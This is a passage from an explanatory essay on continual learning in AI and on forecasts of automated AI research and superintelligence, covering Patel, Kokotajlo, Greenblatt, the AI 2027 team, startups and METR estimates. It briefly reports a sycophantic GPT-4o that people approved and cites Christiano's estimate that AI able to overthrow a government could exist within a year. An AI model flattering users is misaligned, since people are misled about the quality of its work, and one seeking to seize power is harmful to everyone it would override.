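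Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents illustrate how much the first weakness matters, because they got worse when they learned from their own judgements. Progress has also been fastest where an easy outside check can replace self-judgement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete some software tasks that would take a person years, if the tasks are easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

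Greenblatt doubted that on-the-job learning was the main limit on most useful work. In mid-2025, AI agents couldn't match a software engineer given three hours for a task, which is too little time for the engineer's advantage to come from months of accumulated experience. He thought the AIs were bad at acting as agents, or confused. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expected ordinary fine-tuning and a little RL to be enough, but no company had made that easy.

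Greenblatt also roughly estimated what human-like learning would lead to. If a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which he expected soon, equals about 3,300 lifetimes. A developer that matched both the brain's sample efficiency and its computing requirements would therefore have a vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He expected developers to automate AI research fully before they got that far. They could make up for inefficient learning by using many practice environments, and by training one model on far more experience than any person gets and then running many copies of it. OpenBrain's rolling updates use the same approach.

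Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic about the learning problem itself, saying in July 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His remark is hard to weigh because he can see research that outsiders can't, but he also has a commercial reason to sound confident.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about continual learning. He gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel did. He expected AI to take over coding in early 2028 and speed up the search for better algorithms, then speed it up again by taking over the rest of AI research. If research moved ten times as fast, a method for flexible online learning that was four years away at the normal pace would arrive in about five months.

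*AI 2027* doesn't make clear whether OpenBrain's daily updates to Agent-2 use records of real work, but Kokotajlo's comment suggests they do. He described a company that adds another round of training every week and then every day, with "an increasingly high amount of on-the-job real world data". He called this a "janky" solution and said better methods would replace it around the middle of 2027. So in his account, developers can start making rolling updates before anyone has solved continual learning, and the improved agents then help to solve it.

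### How Patel's view changed

Patel answered this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the learning abilities of a child could discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had sought for most of a century. He also noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which seemed unnecessary if the companies expected to automate AI research soon. But they need income in the meantime, so their spending on office skills is weak evidence of what they expect from research agents.

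Patel's objection is stronger for most jobs than for AI research. He described a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought this missed the point, because human workers are valuable when nobody has to build one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task.

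Research on learning methods is different because agents can repeat many of the experiments on small models. The AI system that proved a conjecture about quantum computing in November 2026 shows that a model can discover something new without learning as people do. But a learning method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding that out takes an expensive training run, whereas a proof can be checked as soon as it is finished. Automated researchers could therefore help find the missing method, though perhaps not as quickly as Kokotajlo's argument suggests.

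In the same essay, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He thought companies would probably release a first version in 2026 and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which is consistent with his earlier date of 2032. He compared it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He also expected that the first company to make progress wouldn't dominate the market, because its rivals would see how the feature worked and copy it.

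Patel also expected diminishing returns from adding more agents, perhaps following a power law. For example, if every tenfold increase in the number of agents halved the remaining mistakes, going from one agent to a thousand would remove 87.5% of the mistakes, and going from a thousand to a million would remove only another 11% of the original total. If research followed a similar pattern, a developer could get most of the benefit from a few thousand of its own research agents, without needing millions of customers.

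Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) describes what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. An agent would work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down at the end. If the week went well, a training process would distil what the agent learned into the base model that everyone uses, perhaps by on-policy self-distillation or by practice in simulations. The shared model would get better at work slightly outside its original training, its copies could then take on work a little further outside it, and the cycle would repeat. By then, AI would improve mainly through use instead of training before release.

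This is a form of rolling updates, with experience from individual jobs as the training data. Patel credited a similar idea to Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who imagined specialised agents bringing lessons from their work back to a "hive mind" model. Rolling updates are much less demanding than an AI that learns a job as well as a person does, so they don't contradict Patel's date of 2032. But in June 2025 he had found it hard to see how models could learn on the job at all within a few years.

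The thumbs up is the weakest part of this picture. One verdict covers a week of decisions, and people sometimes approve of bad work, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Distilling private sessions into a shared model could also reveal one customer's secrets to another. Samuel Hammond cited these "thorny privacy issues" as a reason to prefer learning in context. A developer that trained only on its own research agents' sessions would largely avoid the privacy problem, and its researchers could judge the work more carefully than most customers would.

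By November 2026, Patel expected much faster progress than he had before. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, he had predicted that AI companies wouldn't have automated all knowledge work by 2030. Less than a year later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he expected superintelligence by that date. He was defending an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. This is close to the argument he had rejected when Kokotajlo and others made it. He still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he evidently no longer thinks this will delay superintelligence until the 2030s.

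### Companies founded on the problem

Several new companies are betting that today's training methods will never learn efficiently enough. One is Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded. According to Sequoia Capital, they reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, OpenBrain's agents would be learning from the wrong material, because OpenBrain relies heavily on synthetic data.

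Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants new learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and RL, and a design that scales better than the transformer, the network behind today's language models. It also aims to become the world's most automated AI lab, starting with its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. This plan resembles Kokotajlo's prediction that capable agents would be used to find the learning method they lack. Axios (2026) reported that the company was seeking up to $500 million in August 2026, and it had hired researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

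Another startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million to build AI that needs far less training data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder. The top of that range matches Patel's rough figure. The company may replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights.

Investors' interest shows that experienced researchers take the problem seriously, but it is poor evidence that a solution is near. The sums are also small for frontier AI. Core Automation's $500 million would cover less than five days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

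### What 2026 delivered

In December 2025, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, no frontier developer is known to offer a model that keeps learning a particular job by updating its weights, so by that standard the prediction hasn't come true yet.

Douglas has a better case if learning from notes and files counts, since agents made clear gains that way in 2026. But they still struggled with work that builds on itself over a long period, so "satisfying" would overstate their progress.

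Patel's more cautious prediction for 2026 was more accurate. He predicted that companies would release an early version of continual learning that counted as progress, and Cursor's live training of Composer fits that description. Composer didn't learn individual jobs, but Patel had expected the first attempts to be limited.

Safety researchers disagree about how soon continually learning agents will be widespread. A 2026 survey reported answers from nine of them, including staff at METR and Redwood Research. Of the seven who answered this question, five gave less than a 50% chance that such agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with anywhere from 29% to 96% of safety researchers putting the chance below 50%.

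The question's wording probably also affected the answers. One respondent who answered 40% would have said about 65% if the question had included working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security problems. A developer could use such a prototype for its own research long before it was ready for customers. Another respondent thought AI companies might already be closer to continual learning than the survey assumed, because agents working inside them can share a lot through code and skill files.

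The respondents were more inclined to think that continual learning would matter eventually. Four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. "Transformative" meant able to do the work of most full-time jobs or earn more than half of the world's wages.

### *AI 2027* compared with events

Kokotajlo's date for continual learning depends on when AI takes over AI research, and his team's forecasts for that changed a lot in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, using more data and fewer old predictions, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

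In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts daily updates in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario came out. At 90% of the scenario's pace, that progress would take about 23 months, delaying the updates to March 2027. At 70%, it would take 30 months, delaying them to October. But the team graded measures such as benchmark scores and computing power, not how often a company updates its research agents.

The team's main milestone was an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of tasks he thought an Automated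 Coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

A simple model in the August update shows how this kind of forecast works. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He assumed that this gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The time needed is

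5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The calculation has no separate term for continual learning. If the inability to learn on the job became a serious obstacle as AI took on longer projects, the gain would grow more slowly. With a doubling time of ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about alignment, which could slow the trend if it can't improve as fast as technical skill.

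The forecasts changed again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimates for Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress there had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though three months earlier it had lagged well behind the scenario's other measures. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

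Every member of the team now thinks a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. If he is right that automated research would quickly produce continual learning, the new forecast implies that continual learning will arrive earlier too.

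METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, but its numbers are uncertain. Across the range METR considered plausible, AI's contribution would be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shift toward earlier dates was right but that some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

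### From AI research to other jobs

The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Continual learning matters most for this forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. He says people with long timelines usually accept that AI could automate this research, but expect a lack of data from other fields to delay automation there. METR's report has no evidence on that delay, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. He also thinks some of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments.

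A developer can train research agents on its own code, experiments and records, but it doesn't have years of experience inside a hospital laboratory or a law firm. An AI that could learn on the job could gain that experience itself. Continual learning is therefore a more plausible bottleneck for full AGI than for automated AI research.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that even superintelligence requires experience in the outside world. He argued in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. He gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

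Millidge told Patel that superintelligence might not arrive by 2036 if both continual learning remains unsolved and skills learned in training fail to carry over to new situations.

Forecasts still vary widely. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.
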